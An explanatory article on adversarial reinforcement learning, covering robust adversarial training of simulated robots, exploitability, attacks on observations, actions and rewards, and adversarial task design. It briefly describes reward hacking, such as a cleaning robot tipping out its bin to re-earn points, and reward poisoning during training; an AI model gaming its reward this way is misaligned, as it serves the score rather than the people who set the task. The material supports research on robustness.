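# Adversarial rewards and opponents in reinforcement learning: robustness and its failures

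## What an adversarial reward is and what robustness means

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high numerical reward. In adversarial reinforcement learning, a second program, the adversary, also learns, and it earns an adversarial reward when the first one fails. The first program, which the designers want to make robust, is the protagonist. Researchers use adversaries to push simulated robots off balance, pick training tasks, play the other side of a board game, write misleading prompts for a language model that learns to resist them, and find errors in the reward itself. In general, they hope that training against an adversary that looks for the protagonist's weak points will leave the protagonist with fewer of them.

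### States, actions and rewards

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes the standard setup, in which an agent and an environment take turns. The agent observes the state of the environment, chooses an action and receives a reward, which is a single number. The environment then moves to a new state, partly at random. For a walking robot, the state could be its joint angles and velocities, the action how hard to drive each joint, and the reward the distance it has just covered. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. The policy is usually a neural network, and it may be partly random, so that the agent can act differently on two visits to the same state.

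The agent's aim is a high return, the sum of its rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so the agent gets a slightly higher return by earning it sooner. Because the return varies by chance from run to run, training aims to maximize the expected return, which is the average over many runs. Most methods in this field do this with gradients. They run the policy, estimate which small changes to the network's parameters would raise the expected return, make those changes and repeat.

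A high average reward can hide brittleness, which is good performance under the training conditions and a steep drop just outside them. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots to hop and walk under one friction setting and then tested them under others. The rewards of the conventionally trained robots fell sharply.

### Adding a learner that gains from failure

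Pinto and colleagues' remedy, known by its initials as RARL, was a second policy that applies forces to the robot's body. At every step both policies observe the state and both act. If the protagonist receives reward r, the adversary receives −r. One side's gain is exactly the other's loss, which makes this a zero-sum game. Write π for the protagonist's policy, ν for the adversary's, and J(π, ν) for the protagonist's expected return when the two meet. The objective is then

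max_π min_ν J(π, ν), where J(π, ν) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

We read it from the inside out. For each policy π, we first find the adversary that does the most damage. We then choose the policy whose worst result is best.

The adversary here replies to a protagonist that has already committed itself. Swapping the order can only help the protagonist or leave its result unchanged. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the same formulation in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, nearly a decade after RARL, and note that with finitely many states and actions both orders give the same number, called the value of the game. Robot joints and pushes vary continuously, so the finite guarantee does not cover them directly, and some zero-sum games with infinitely many strategies have no value.

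### Rock, paper, scissors

The remaining concepts are easiest to see in a game that lasts one move. A win pays 1, a loss −1 and a draw nothing. Take a player who chooses rock 50% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 20%. Against a copy of itself it breaks even, as any policy must by symmetry. Against an opponent who always plays paper, it loses whenever it chooses rock and wins only when it chooses scissors:

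0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 per game

The same player gains 0.1 against constant rock and 0.2 against constant scissors. Constant paper is therefore the best response, meaning the policy that scores highest against one fixed opponent. Mixing moves would not improve on it, because a mixture's result is an average of the results for constant rock, paper and scissors.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies from which no player gains by changing its own policy alone. Two copies of the 50/30/20 player tie on average, but they are not in equilibrium, because either could switch to always playing paper and average 0.3. In the only equilibrium, both players choose each move a third of the time. The game's value is 0, and no opponent can make the uniform player average less than that.

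Exploitability measures how much a best-responding opponent gains against a policy beyond the value of the game. It is 0.3 for the lopsided player and 0 for the uniform one. Papers differ in how they score a pair of policies. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) averages the two players' exploitabilities, which gives 0.3 for two lopsided players, while *Off-Policy Exploitability-Evaluation in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2020) adds them, which gives 0.6. Both measures are zero at an equilibrium, but their other values can't be compared directly.

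This game shows the main problem with self-play, which means training a learner against itself, its earlier versions or a partner that trains at the same time. The lopsided player breaks even against itself, so its score doesn't reveal its weakness. If a learner does find the weakness and switches to paper, the best response is scissors, and the best response to scissors is rock, so a learner that always responds to the latest opponent cycles forever. Murphy describes an old remedy, fictitious play, in which each player responds to the average of the opponent's play so far. In finite two-player zero-sum games, the players' average policies then approach an equilibrium, though their latest policies may not.

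Evolutionary methods can go through the same cycle without computing a gradient. An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of policies, scores each one, discards the weak and replaces them with randomly altered copies of the strong. The population improves through this selection, without any individual working out how to change its own parameters. In competitive coevolution there are two or more populations, and an individual's score, called its fitness, depends on how often it beats members of the others. Among 50/30/20 players, a mutant that plays paper more often outscores its neighbours and leaves more copies, until paper is so common that scissors scores better. Because fitness is relative, a score can rise only because the opponents got worse, or stay flat while both sides steadily improve.

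### The argument for robustness

Suppose training has found an exact equilibrium, with policies π* and ν* and value v. By definition the adversary cannot gain by changing its policy alone, and in a zero-sum game that means it cannot lower the protagonist's return. So for every adversary policy ν,

J(π*, ν) ≥ J(π*, ν*) = v

The protagonist gets an expected return of at least v against any opponent, including those it never met in training. This makes the argument attractive because nobody has to list the dangers in advance. However, the guarantee covers only expected return, so single games can still go badly, and v may be low. It also doesn't ensure that the protagonist gains anything from an opponent's weakness. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who chooses uniformly at random only breaks even on average against someone who always plays paper.

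The inequality itself is beyond dispute. Whether it says anything about a trained system depends on what one has to assume to use it.

**Training has to reach the equilibrium.** Murphy reports that self-play provably converges in zero-sum games of perfect information, where both sides see everything, as in chess. With hidden information, as in poker, it can oscillate and leave policies that are easy to exploit. But the proofs concern idealised procedures, and a program trained in practice can be exploitable even in a perfect-information game. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an adversary that won more than 97% of its games against a self-play Go program running at superhuman strength. *ApproxED* (2023), which proposes new methods for finding equilibria in games with continuous actions, describes earlier techniques as usually cycling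 or diverging.

For robot control, Wu and colleagues cite work in which RARL has trouble converging even in linear-quadratic problems, which have linear dynamics and a quadratic cost and are about the easiest in control theory. With neural networks, the objective is generally neither convex for the side that minimises nor concave for the side that maximises, and the standard convergence arguments rely on both properties. Training can also fail because the adversary pushes too hard, so that the robot keeps falling and learns little about walking.

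It is also hard to check whether training has reached an equilibrium. Computing an exact best response requires a pass through the whole game tree, and Timbers and colleagues estimate that two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has about 10¹⁶⁰ decision points. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (2020) proves that, in the worst case, learning a best response to a fixed opponent is harder than learning the equilibrium. Researchers can instead freeze the policy and train an adversary against it, which is an ordinary single-agent reinforcement learning problem. The adversary's winnings are a lower bound on the policy's exploitability. If it wins nothing, the policy may be sound, or the adversary may be too weak to exploit it.

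**The adversary's options have to cover the threats that matter.** The minimum in the objective is only over things the adversary can do, so a protagonist in equilibrium with an adversary that pushes on its feet has a guarantee only against those pushes, up to the maximum force. Pinto and colleagues expect this training to protect against other problems too, because a modelling error such as wrong friction acts on the robot like an extra force. This is a reasonable hypothesis about physics, and their tests with altered mass and friction supported it, but it doesn't follow from the game itself.

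Designers have to limit the adversary's power. As Pinto and colleagues point out, an adversary that is too strong can always stop the protagonist from doing its task, and training against one with no strength is the same as ordinary training. The useful range is somewhere in between, but the theory does not determine where.

**The reward has to measure the right thing.** Value, equilibrium and exploitability are all defined in terms of r. If r is a poor measure of what the designers wanted, an agent can increase it in ways that do not serve their purpose, which is called reward hacking. For example, a cleaning robot that earns a point for each piece of rubbish it drops in the bin can keep earning points by tipping the bin out and filling it again. Training this robot against an adversary that jostles it will teach it to keep doing this while being jostled. The resulting behaviour would be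 robust in the sense of the inequality above but useless for cleaning.

### Robust to what?

The term "robust" is vague on its own because agents fail for unrelated reasons. Physical conditions may differ from those in simulation, such as a slippery floor or a heavier load, without anyone trying to make the agent fall. With a hostile opponent or input, whoever chooses the moves, sensor readings or prompts can look for the agent's particular weakness and exploit it repeatedly. The reward may also contain errors, which training then pushes the agent to exploit.

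A common notation can make these look more alike than they are. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities*, a survey, write robust reinforcement learning as a single problem:

max_π min_U J(π, U)

U stands for whatever is uncertain, which may be the agent's observations, its actions, the environment's transitions from state to state, or the reward. It ranges over a set that somebody has to specify. An engineer can name a plausible range for friction, but specifying the set is much harder for the reward. The survey's formulas allow for a reward that varies within a known set and for an attacker who tampers with it, but a reward that its designers wrote in good faith and got wrong will lie outside the set unless they suspected the mistake. The same is true of a reward model, a network trained on preference data to score outputs,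 whose errors nobody has anticipated.

Results may not carry over even within one target. In Pinto and colleagues' experiments, robots trained with RARL held up better than the baseline against freshly trained adversaries. *Enforcing robust control guarantees within neural network policies* (2020) compared several controllers under normal dynamics and under adversarial disturbances within fixed bounds. Under attack, conventional controllers diverged or did very badly, and RARL either became unstable or had much larger losses than the provably robust methods. RARL was the competing baseline, which is a reason for some caution, but training against an adversary clearly did not make it safe from adversaries.

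Claims of robustness also differ in whether they concern the average case or the worst case. Pinto and colleagues distinguish the average return over all plausible physical conditions from the average over only the worst few per cent of outcomes, and they use the adversary as an efficient way to sample those worst outcomes. Giving the adversary more force concentrates training on worse outcomes, which tends to make policies more conservative. Xu and colleagues describe methods that use some knowledge of how likely the various conditions are, and these tend to produce less conservative policies than methods that guard against every condition in the set.

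The gap between the two measures can be large. Timbers and colleagues used a standard policy-gradient method to train an agent for 100,000 episodes on Leduc poker, a miniature version of the game. The agent lost 0.72 per game to an opponent produced by an algorithm designed to approach equilibrium. Judged by those matches alone, it would have seemed mediocre, but a perfect best response would have won about 2.4 per game against it, slightly more than against a player who acts at random.

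Worst-case scores can also be misleading. Timbers and colleagues note that a strong chess program with one clever losing line and a program that always resigns have the same exploitability, because a perfect opponent beats both every time. They suggest also measuring how hard the exploit is to learn, for instance by how much training the adversary needs. A weakness that takes more compute to find than the victim's entire training is a different sort of problem from one that can be found in an afternoon. Wang and colleagues likewise report how much compute their adversary used alongside its win rate.

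## Adversaries that disturb the agent's body, actions or observations

The adversary in RARL pushes on a simulated robot. Pinto and colleagues took the idea from control theory, where engineers have long treated model errors as disturbances from an opponent, and from a 2005 method by Morimoto and Doya that paired a learning controller with a learning "disturber". They used deep neural networks for both the controller and the adversary.

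The adversary doesn't need the same abilities as the robot. It could share the robot's controls, but Pinto and colleagues preferred to choose where its forces are applied. It pushes on both feet of a two-legged walker, the single foot of a hopper, and the torso and both feet of the half-cheetah, a two-dimensional, two-legged runner. In the other two tasks, it pushes on the centre of a three-link swimmer and the middle of a pole balanced on a cart.

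Training alternates between the two sides:

1. Both policies start with random parameters.
2. The adversary's policy stays frozen while the protagonist trains for a set number of updates. For each update, the program runs the two together, records what happened and adjusts the protagonist to earn more.
3. The protagonist's policy then stays frozen while the adversary trains in the same way, with the sign of every reward flipped.
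4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, for 100 iterations on the pole and 500 on the other tasks.

The protagonist and the adversary both learn with trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a gradient method that limits how much each update can change a policy. Pinto and colleagues keep retraining the adversary because a protagonist trained against a fixed one could overfit to its pushes.

The adversary learns pushes that make physical sense. If the cart is still and the pole leans, the adversary pushes the pole further over. If the cart is moving fast with the pole upright, it pushes in the direction of travel, so the cart has to speed up to stay underneath and may run out of track. A push the other way would do less harm, since the cart could slow down.

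### What the pushes taught

Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task with RARL and 50 with the baseline, TRPO with no adversary, from different random starts. With no disturbance at test time, the RARL policies had the higher average return on all four of the harder tasks. The results were more mixed for the best policy from each method. RARL's scored higher on the half-cheetah (5,444 against 5,093) and the walker (5,854 against 5,418), but slightly lower on the swimmer (354 against 358) and the hopper (3,590 against 3,614). Both methods reached 1,000 on the pole.

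So training with the pushes barely reduced performance in undisturbed conditions and sometimes improved it. This may be because ordinary training on these tasks is unreliable. Pinto and colleagues note that only a small fraction of runs on the walker produce a stable gait.

Pinto and colleagues attribute RARL's better results against new adversaries to training on similar ones. They also tested the policies with altered physics, changing the mass of the robot's torso (or of the pole) and the friction of the ground, neither of which had varied in training. On the hopper and half-cheetah, RARL's policies beat the baseline for most combinations of mass and friction. The paper shows these results only as plots without numbers, so the size of the advantage is hard to state.

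This evidence is limited in two ways. The baseline robots were trained without any pushes, and no robots were trained under random pushes for comparison, so the experiments can't separate the benefit of a learning adversary from the benefit of being pushed at all. The tests also took place only in simulation, although the motivation was to transfer policies to real robots. Changing mass and friction in the simulator is a reasonable but imperfect substitute for testing on real robots.

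### The strength budget

A designer can cap the adversary's force, as Pinto and colleagues do, or charge for it. Control theorists often charge, and a one-dimensional example shows what can go wrong. Let y be how far a system has strayed from its target, and let Py² be the cost still to come from there, with P positive. The adversary can add a push w, for which it pays λw². It therefore maximises

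P(y + w)² − λw²

If the price λ is greater than P, the best push is Py/(λ − P), and the cost rises from Py² to

λPy²/(λ − P)

The adversary doubles the cost at λ = 2P and multiplies it by 11 at λ = 1.1P. When λ is P or less, the adversary has no best push, because pushing harder always gains the adversary more than it loses. *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control* (2022) derives the corresponding condition for systems with many dimensions and states that beyond it the adversary "may supply arbitrarily large perturbations".

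The useful range can therefore end abruptly. Where it ends also depends on P, and thus on the system and controller, so a penalty that works for one robot may fail badly for another.

Systems that are hard to stabilise can tolerate the least disturbance from an adversary. Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022) point out in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint* that learning to destabilise such a system is easier than learning to stabilise it. The adversary therefore improves faster than the protagonist, which can end up less robust than before.

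Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*, studied simulated electricity grids in which an adversary disconnects power lines. A line is either connected or not, so they couldn't limit the size of each disturbance and instead limited the adversary to acting once every k steps. Without this limit, repeated blackouts would have left the protagonist little normal operation to learn from.

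Pan and colleagues trained adversaries against winning programs from a competition in power grid control. The adversaries reduced the programs' performance by more than 90%. On a network with 118 nodes, random line disconnections cut one winner's average run before a blackout from 738 steps to 55. Much of the weakness was therefore to losing lines in general, and random disconnections were enough to expose it.

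Pan and colleagues also departed from RARL by training the defence against a single frozen adversary instead of alternating. They cite evidence that alternating training converges slowly and adds no robustness. They started from a competition-winning agent and report that further training significantly improved it both with and without attacks, and against different adversaries. This is some evidence against Pinto and colleagues' worry about overfitting to a fixed opponent, though Pan and colleagues left testing the alternating version to future work.

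### Actions, observations and rewards

Besides applying a force to the robot's body, an adversary can interfere with its commands. The agent chooses action a, but the environment carries out a + δ, where δ is the adversary's change. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (Nie, Fu and colleagues, 2025) caps the size of each component of δ at a budget ε. It also describes two earlier models from Tessler and colleagues, in which the adversary's action either replaces the agent's with a fixed probability or is blended with it. All three models can represent imprecise motors and outside disturbances as well as deliberate attacks.

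Forces and altered actions change the real state, and the agent then sees the result, whereas interference with observations changes only what the agent sees. Tampering with a car's GPS signal does not move the car, but its driving policy acts as if the car were somewhere else.

If an adversary with a fixed policy applies forces, the protagonist faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with unusual physics. If the adversary falsifies observations instead, the problem is of a harder kind, because the protagonist can no longer tell which state it is in and may need to remember earlier observations to work it out. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) illustrate this in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* with a small grid containing a target and some traps. The agent's policy is optimal and stored as a simple table, so the attack does not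 depend on fooling a neural network. An adversary that shifts the agent's perceived position by one square can still send it into traps repeatedly. A policy with a memory of only eight internal states almost completely cancels the attack.

Finding the worst attack on a frozen policy is the easier half of the task, because it is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which the adversary's action is the false observation it shows the victim. The adversary doesn't need access to the victim's parameters. Infinite training on a small problem gives the optimal adversary, but neural networks give only an approximation, which is why Zhang, Chen and colleagues put "optimal" in quotation marks.

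They trained such adversaries against simulated robots that had learned with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used gradient method. The four-legged "ant" scored an average of 5,687 without an attack and 5,261 when random noise disturbed its observations. Under the learned adversary, with the same limit on the size of the disturbance, it started walking the wrong way and averaged −872. The best earlier attack had brought it almost to a standstill, with a score of 268. Tested only with random noise, this robot would have seemed fairly robust.

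Zhang, Chen and colleagues defended the agent by alternating training between it and the learned adversary, much as in RARL. They also tried giving the policy a memory and adding a smoothness penalty, which trains the network to keep its action nearly the same when its input changes slightly. For each method they trained 21 agents, attacked all of them and reported the one with median robustness. The table gives average returns. "Worst attack" is the most damaging of six types of attack, which together included hundreds of adversaries.

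| Robot | Ordinary PPO, no attack | Ordinary PPO, worst attack | Learned adversary only, worst attack | Smoothness penalty only, worst attack | Adversary, memory and smoothness, no attack | Adversary, memory and smoothness, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 | 636 | 976 | 1,076 | 3,291 | 1,772 |
| Walker | 4,472 | 1,086 | 2,213 | 2,908 | 3,842 | 3,239 |
| Ant | 5,687 | −872 | 33 | 2,511 | 5,359 | 3,765 |
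| Half-cheetah | 7,117 | −660 | 2,170 | 3,028 | 6,157 | 4,806 |

The combination is clearly the most robust. It lowered the undisturbed return by 14% on the walker, 13% on the half-cheetah and 6% on the ant, and did not lower it on the hopper. But the adversary accounts for only part of the robustness. Training with the adversary alone did worse than the smoothness penalty on all four robots, and barely helped on the ant. Zhang, Chen and colleagues write that it beat the penalty on the hopper and walker, but their table does not support this, though the scores vary so much between episodes that the hopper result is close to a tie. Memory without an adversary was no defence either, and the half-cheetah scored −886 with it.

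Their explanation is that a policy can be weak in two ways. The network may overreact to a tiny change in its input, which smoothing corrects. Or the policy itself may be risky, like a route along a cliff edge, where even a smooth network will eventually make a fatal mistake. Training against an adversary can teach the agent to take another route. The results fit this explanation. For example, the smoothness penalty alone made the half-cheetah steady but slow, and its return was only 3,632 even with no attack.

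The remaining channel is the reward, which an attacker has to corrupt during training because a trained policy normally runs without using its reward. The effect can be permanent, so the attacker doesn't need to keep intervening, as someone pushing a robot would. Zhang, Chen and colleagues mention research on "policy teaching" and "policy poisoning", in which someone manipulates the reward or cost signal to make the agent learn a policy of their choosing. They compare this to poisoning the data of an ordinary machine learning system.

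A budget on rewards is at least easy to reason about. If the attacker can change each reward by at most ε, the discounted return of any policy changes by at most

ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ)

If an adversary changes each reward by at most ε, the discounted return changes by at most ε/(1−γ), which is 100ε when γ is 0.99. A policy whose true return exceeds another's by more than 200ε will therefore still score higher after the tampering. There is no such guarantee for tampering with observations, because a tiny change in a network's input can produce a completely different action.

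### How alternation can destabilise a system

Pinto and colleagues list more consistent training as one of RARL's benefits, since its results on tasks such as the hopper varied less between random starts. In *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020) found that the same alternating scheme can easily destabilize an initially stable linear-quadratic system.

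Their main example is small enough to follow by hand. The state is a single number x, which we can think of as how far something leans. The protagonist's action is u = −Kx and the adversary's is w = −Lx, so each side has just one number to learn. With the constants in the example, the next state is

x′ = (2.7 + 0.45K + 0.15L)x

If neither side acts, the lean grows 2.7-fold at every step. The system is stable when the number in brackets lies between −1 and 1. The protagonist tries to minimise, and the adversary to maximise, the running total of

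x² + u² − 2.0736w²

The last term penalizes the adversary for pushing. Because the game is zero-sum, it lowers the protagonist's cost by the same amount. At the equilibrium, K is about −5.50 and L is about 0.88, so the bracket is a comfortable 0.36.

If training starts from K = −4.6 with no adversary, the bracket is 0.63, so the controller works. If the adversary then trains against this fixed controller, L rises, and when it passes about 2.47 the bracket exceeds 1 and the lean grows without limit. The adversary has no best response to this controller because it can always gain more by pushing harder. The penalty on force was large enough for the equilibrium controller but too small for this one.

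Starting from a better controller does not always help. With K = −6.6, the adversary does have a best response, at L = −2.56, and the system stays stable. Problems arise when the adversary is then frozen and the protagonist trains. At this value of L, the adversary's pushes earn the protagonist a credit of about 13.6x² per step, while its own penalty is (1 + K²)x². Once K is closer to zero than about −3.5, the credit exceeds the penalty, and the protagonist receives a net reward on every step, which grows as the system leans further. Training therefore moves K towards −2.9, where the bracket reaches 1 and the lean no longer dies away. This is a simple example of reward hacking, because the protagonist improves its score by collecting credit for the adversary's effort and no longer benefits from keeping the system upright.

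Zhang, Hu and Başar calculated the gradients exactly, so noisy data cannot explain either failure. Their remedy is to start with a controller that is already stable against its worst-case adversary, and to train the adversary to completion before each small update of the controller. They prove that under these conditions the controller stays robustly stable throughout training and converges to the equilibrium. They also give a method for repairing a bad starting point. After they applied it to K = −4.6, even simply alternating single updates of the controller and adversary reached the equilibrium. However, other schedules sometimes failed from a good start, and the researchers do not know exactly which starting points those schedules need.

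These examples show that alternating training can fail to find an equilibrium even when one exists. They don't prove that RARL will make a simulated hopper fall. Their adversary is penalized for using force but has no cap on it, whereas Pinto and colleagues' adversary had a cap. The examples also assume linear physics, and a real robot's physics is not linear.

### Anticipating the adversary's reply

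In a zero-sum game, the adversary has no incentive to leave the task solvable. *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) shows this in a simulated driving task. The protagonist has to merge onto a highway before its ramp ends, and the adversary controls how aggressively another car drives. After about 20 training iterations, the adversary had learned to block the lane before the protagonist could enter it, and the protagonist then learned only to drive to the end of the ramp.

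Huang and colleagues changed the adversary's reward. Write J for the protagonist's expected return and V* for the highest return that any driver could get in the conditions the adversary has created. The adversary then maximises

α(−J) + (1 − α)V*

When α = 1, this is the zero-sum game. With a lower α, the adversary also gains when the task is possible, so it looks for situations that a good driver could handle but the current protagonist cannot. At α = 0.5, its reward is half the protagonist's regret, the gap between the best achievable return, V*, and the protagonist's actual return. Since V* is not known exactly, Huang and colleagues estimate it by training a third agent, called the oracle, in the adversary's current conditions.

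They also changed how the protagonist learns. In alternating training, the protagonist computes its gradient as though the adversary would stay the same. But in reality it commits to a policy first, and the disturbances come afterwards. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves and a follower replies. If θ stands for the protagonist's parameters and ψ for those of the adversary's best reply, the leader's full gradient is

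dJ/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + (dψ/dθ)(∂J/∂ψ)

Ordinary training uses only ∂J/∂θ. The added term accounts for how changing the protagonist's policy would change the adversary's response, and how that change would affect the return. In a smooth zero-sum game with a fully trained adversary, the term is normally zero, because small changes to ψ leave J unchanged. It matters when the adversary is only partly trained, or when its reward isn't the exact opposite of the protagonist's, as with α below 1.

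On the highway, the car trained with the new method learned to merge and then move straight to the far lane, away from the other car. It held up much better than a car given zero-sum training when Huang and colleagues varied the other car's aggressiveness. But the two methods differed in both the adversary's reward and the learning rule, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered.

The second task, landing a simulated spacecraft whose commands arrive late, tests the two changes separately. With α at 0.4 or 0.5, the landers handled delays well. At 0 they were not robust, and at 0.6 and 1 they were too cautious. With α held at 0.5, the anticipating rule gave steadier training and less variable results than two standard rules. Both changes therefore seem to help, though each method was tested on just five random seeds. Every method did badly at delays of more than four steps.

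The method takes a lot of computation. It trains an extra agent, and the added gradient term requires a matrix of second derivatives whose size grows with the square of the number of parameters. For a small policy with 5,000 parameters, the matrix has 25 million entries. Huang and colleagues leave less computationally intensive approximations to future work.

### Worst-case training without an attacker

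Learning an attacker also requires extra experience of the environment. In *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022) calculate the worst case instead. Their attacker can alter each observation by a limited amount. For each state, they compute bounds on the policy network's output under every permitted alteration, which gives a set of actions that an attacker might be able to induce.

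They then train a second network, which they call the worst-attack critic, to estimate the return if the attacker always induces the worst of these actions. For state s and action a, it learns to satisfy

Q(s, a) = E[r + γ min Q(s′, a′)]

where s′ is the next state and the minimum is over the actions a′ that an attacker might induce there. The usual estimate of a policy's value would take the action that the policy actually chooses. Because the rule looks ahead through every future step, it penalises a state from which one wrong action leads to disaster, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. The policy trains to do well by both the ordinary estimate and the worst-case one. It also gets a smoothness penalty that weighs more heavily in states where the choice of action matters most, such as the moment in the video game Pong when the ball reaches the paddle.

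The method saves training steps because the critic can learn from experience that the agent has already gathered. Liang and colleagues needed half the training steps of methods with a learned attacker on the hopper, walker and half-cheetah, and three quarters on the ant. On the walker, they also report 20% more return under the strongest attack than the best earlier method, which used a learned attacker.

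The walker trained against an attacker defended itself by hopping on one leg, which Liang and colleagues suspect is overfitting to that attacker. Liang and colleagues' own walker learned to lower its body instead. This is only an anecdote, but it is the sort of result one would expect if training against a single adversary is too narrow.

The method also works on video games, where the agent sees raw pixels and training an attacker is especially slow. In BankHeist, an ordinary agent's score fell from 1,308 to 102 when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 3 brightness levels out of 255. The score of Liang and colleagues' agent fell from 1,220 to 754, while the scores of agents trained with two earlier defences fell to 489 and 508. Liang and colleagues' agent took 18 hours to train, compared with 35 and 17 hours for the agents with the earlier defences.

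The calculation uses loose bounds on the network's output, so the set of actions includes some that no attacker could induce, and the calculation overestimates how bad the worst case is. Tighter bounds might allow better policies. The calculation also covers only small changes spread over the whole observation, not a conspicuous patch stuck on one part of the camera's view.

Nie and colleagues' 2025 method applies the same approach to actions. The set is simpler to describe here because the attacker can shift each component of the chosen action by up to ε, so the method does not need to bound the network's output. Their critic evaluates the policy under the most damaging shift at every future step. They prove that if the calculation is exact, each round of training leaves the policy at least as good against its worst adversary, and the process converges to the policy that does best by that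 measure. The neural network versions search for the worst shift by gradient descent, which may miss it, so the proof does not strictly apply to them.

Nie and colleagues report that the method improves robustness to several kinds of action attack without reducing ordinary performance or requiring more training data. The method still has to trade ordinary return, weighted by ω, against worst-case return, weighted by 1 − ω. Suppose one action is worth 10 if the robot carries it out precisely and 0 if the attacker shifts it, and another is worth 8 and 7 in the same two cases. With ω at 0.5, the combined scores are 5 and 7.5, so the robot chooses the second, safer action. With ω at 0.9, they are 9 and 7.9, so it chooses the first. The gradients for the two objectives can also conflict. When they do, the version of the method for deterministic policies removes from each gradient the part that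 opposes the other before updating the policy.

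## Adversaries that choose the training tasks

An adversary can also choose the agent's task before the agent starts work. A simulator's designers leave some settings free, such as the positions of the walls in a maze, and a program picks their values. Each set of values makes one level. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) calls this unsupervised environment design. Most experiments use mazes, race tracks or rough terrain, though language models can also set problems for themselves.

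The simplest way to choose training tasks is domain randomization, which draws levels at random without an adversary. It takes little compute, so it is the baseline that a task-choosing adversary has to beat. In maze tasks, however, randomly placed blocks seldom line up into walls, so an agent may finish training without having seen anything like a proper maze.

### Why an adversary paid for failure builds impossible tasks

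For example, a second agent might score 0.9 on maze A while the protagonist scores 0.3. On maze B, a wall seals off the goal, so both score 0. An adversary whose reward is the negative of the protagonist's return gets −0.3 for A and 0 for B, so it learns to build mazes like B. The protagonist can't improve there, because every policy scores 0. A strength budget helps less here than with pushes, since one block can close the only corridor.

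The incentive changes if the adversary's reward is the protagonist's regret, as it partly was for Huang and colleagues' driving adversary. If we use the second agent's score as the best achievable return, regret is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 on A and 0 on B, so the adversary prefers A.

Among the levels that the protagonist fails, the easier ones also have higher regret. In Dennis and colleagues' mazes, an agent that reaches the goal after M of the T permitted steps scores 1 − 0.9M/T. Suppose the limit is 250 steps and the protagonist fails two mazes, which a good agent could solve in 25 and 125 steps. Regret is then 0.91 on the first and 0.55 on the second, so the adversary gets more reward for setting the first. Once the protagonist has mastered that maze, its regret disappears and the adversary has to find a harder one, which creates a curriculum without anyone planning it.

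### How PAIRED works

Nobody knows the best achievable return on a fresh maze, so Dennis and colleagues estimate it with a second agent, the antagonist. Their method, PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design), trains three networks together. One round goes as follows:

1. The environment designer, which is the adversary here, builds a maze on an empty floor of 13 × 13 tiles. It places the agent, then the goal, then up to 50 blocks. A block placed on an occupied tile has no effect, so the designer can use fewer than 50.
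2. The protagonist attempts the maze several times, seeing only a 5 × 5 patch of it at any moment. The program averages its returns.
3. The antagonist attempts the same maze several times, and the program takes its best return.
4. The program subtracts the protagonist's average from the antagonist's best. This is the regret estimate.
5. All three networks update. The designer and the antagonist each receive the estimate as their reward, and the protagonist receives its negative.

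Dennis and colleagues also tried replacing regret with the ordinary maze reward for the protagonist and antagonist in step 5, while the designer still earned regret. The agents then learned to solve more complex mazes, probably because the maze reward is less noisy than regret, which also depends on the other agent's luck. The agents in the transfer tests below were trained on regret.

How much the designer controls also matters. When Dennis and colleagues let the designer fill any number of tiles, the paths that agents could solve averaged about 2 steps, compared with about 15 in the 50-block version. They suspect that an untrained designer with that much freedom mostly produces impossible mazes, where both agents score 0, so the designer has nothing to learn from.

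### What minimax regret guarantees

Write θ for a level, J(π, θ) for the return of policy π on it, and V*(θ) for the best return any policy could get there. A minimax-regret policy achieves

min_π max_θ [V*(θ) − J(π, θ)]

Dennis and colleagues prove that PAIRED's protagonist has such a policy if the three learners are in a Nash equilibrium and the designer and antagonist are jointly playing a best response to the protagonist. The designer and antagonist can then be treated as a single player in a zero-sum game against the protagonist, so the standard minimax theorem applies.

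The result fails without the second condition. Suppose both agents solve maze A perfectly and neither can solve maze C, which is solvable. The designer always builds A. It would gain nothing by switching to C, where both agents score 0, and the antagonist would gain nothing by learning C, which never comes up. No learner can gain by changing alone, so this is an equilibrium, even though the protagonist fails C. Without the second condition, Dennis and colleagues can prove only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist on every level, which is a weak guarantee if the antagonist performs poorly. They don't prove that training reaches either kind of equilibrium.

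They also show that minimax regret suits tasks that clearly separate success from failure, meaning that the gap between success scores and failure scores is larger than the spread within either group. If one policy can succeed on every solvable level of such a task, a minimax-regret policy does too. Plain minimax doesn't guarantee this. In one of their examples with two levels, one policy scores 0 on both, while another scores 100 on the first and −1 on the second, where success is impossible. Plain minimax selects the first policy because its worst score is 0 rather than −1.

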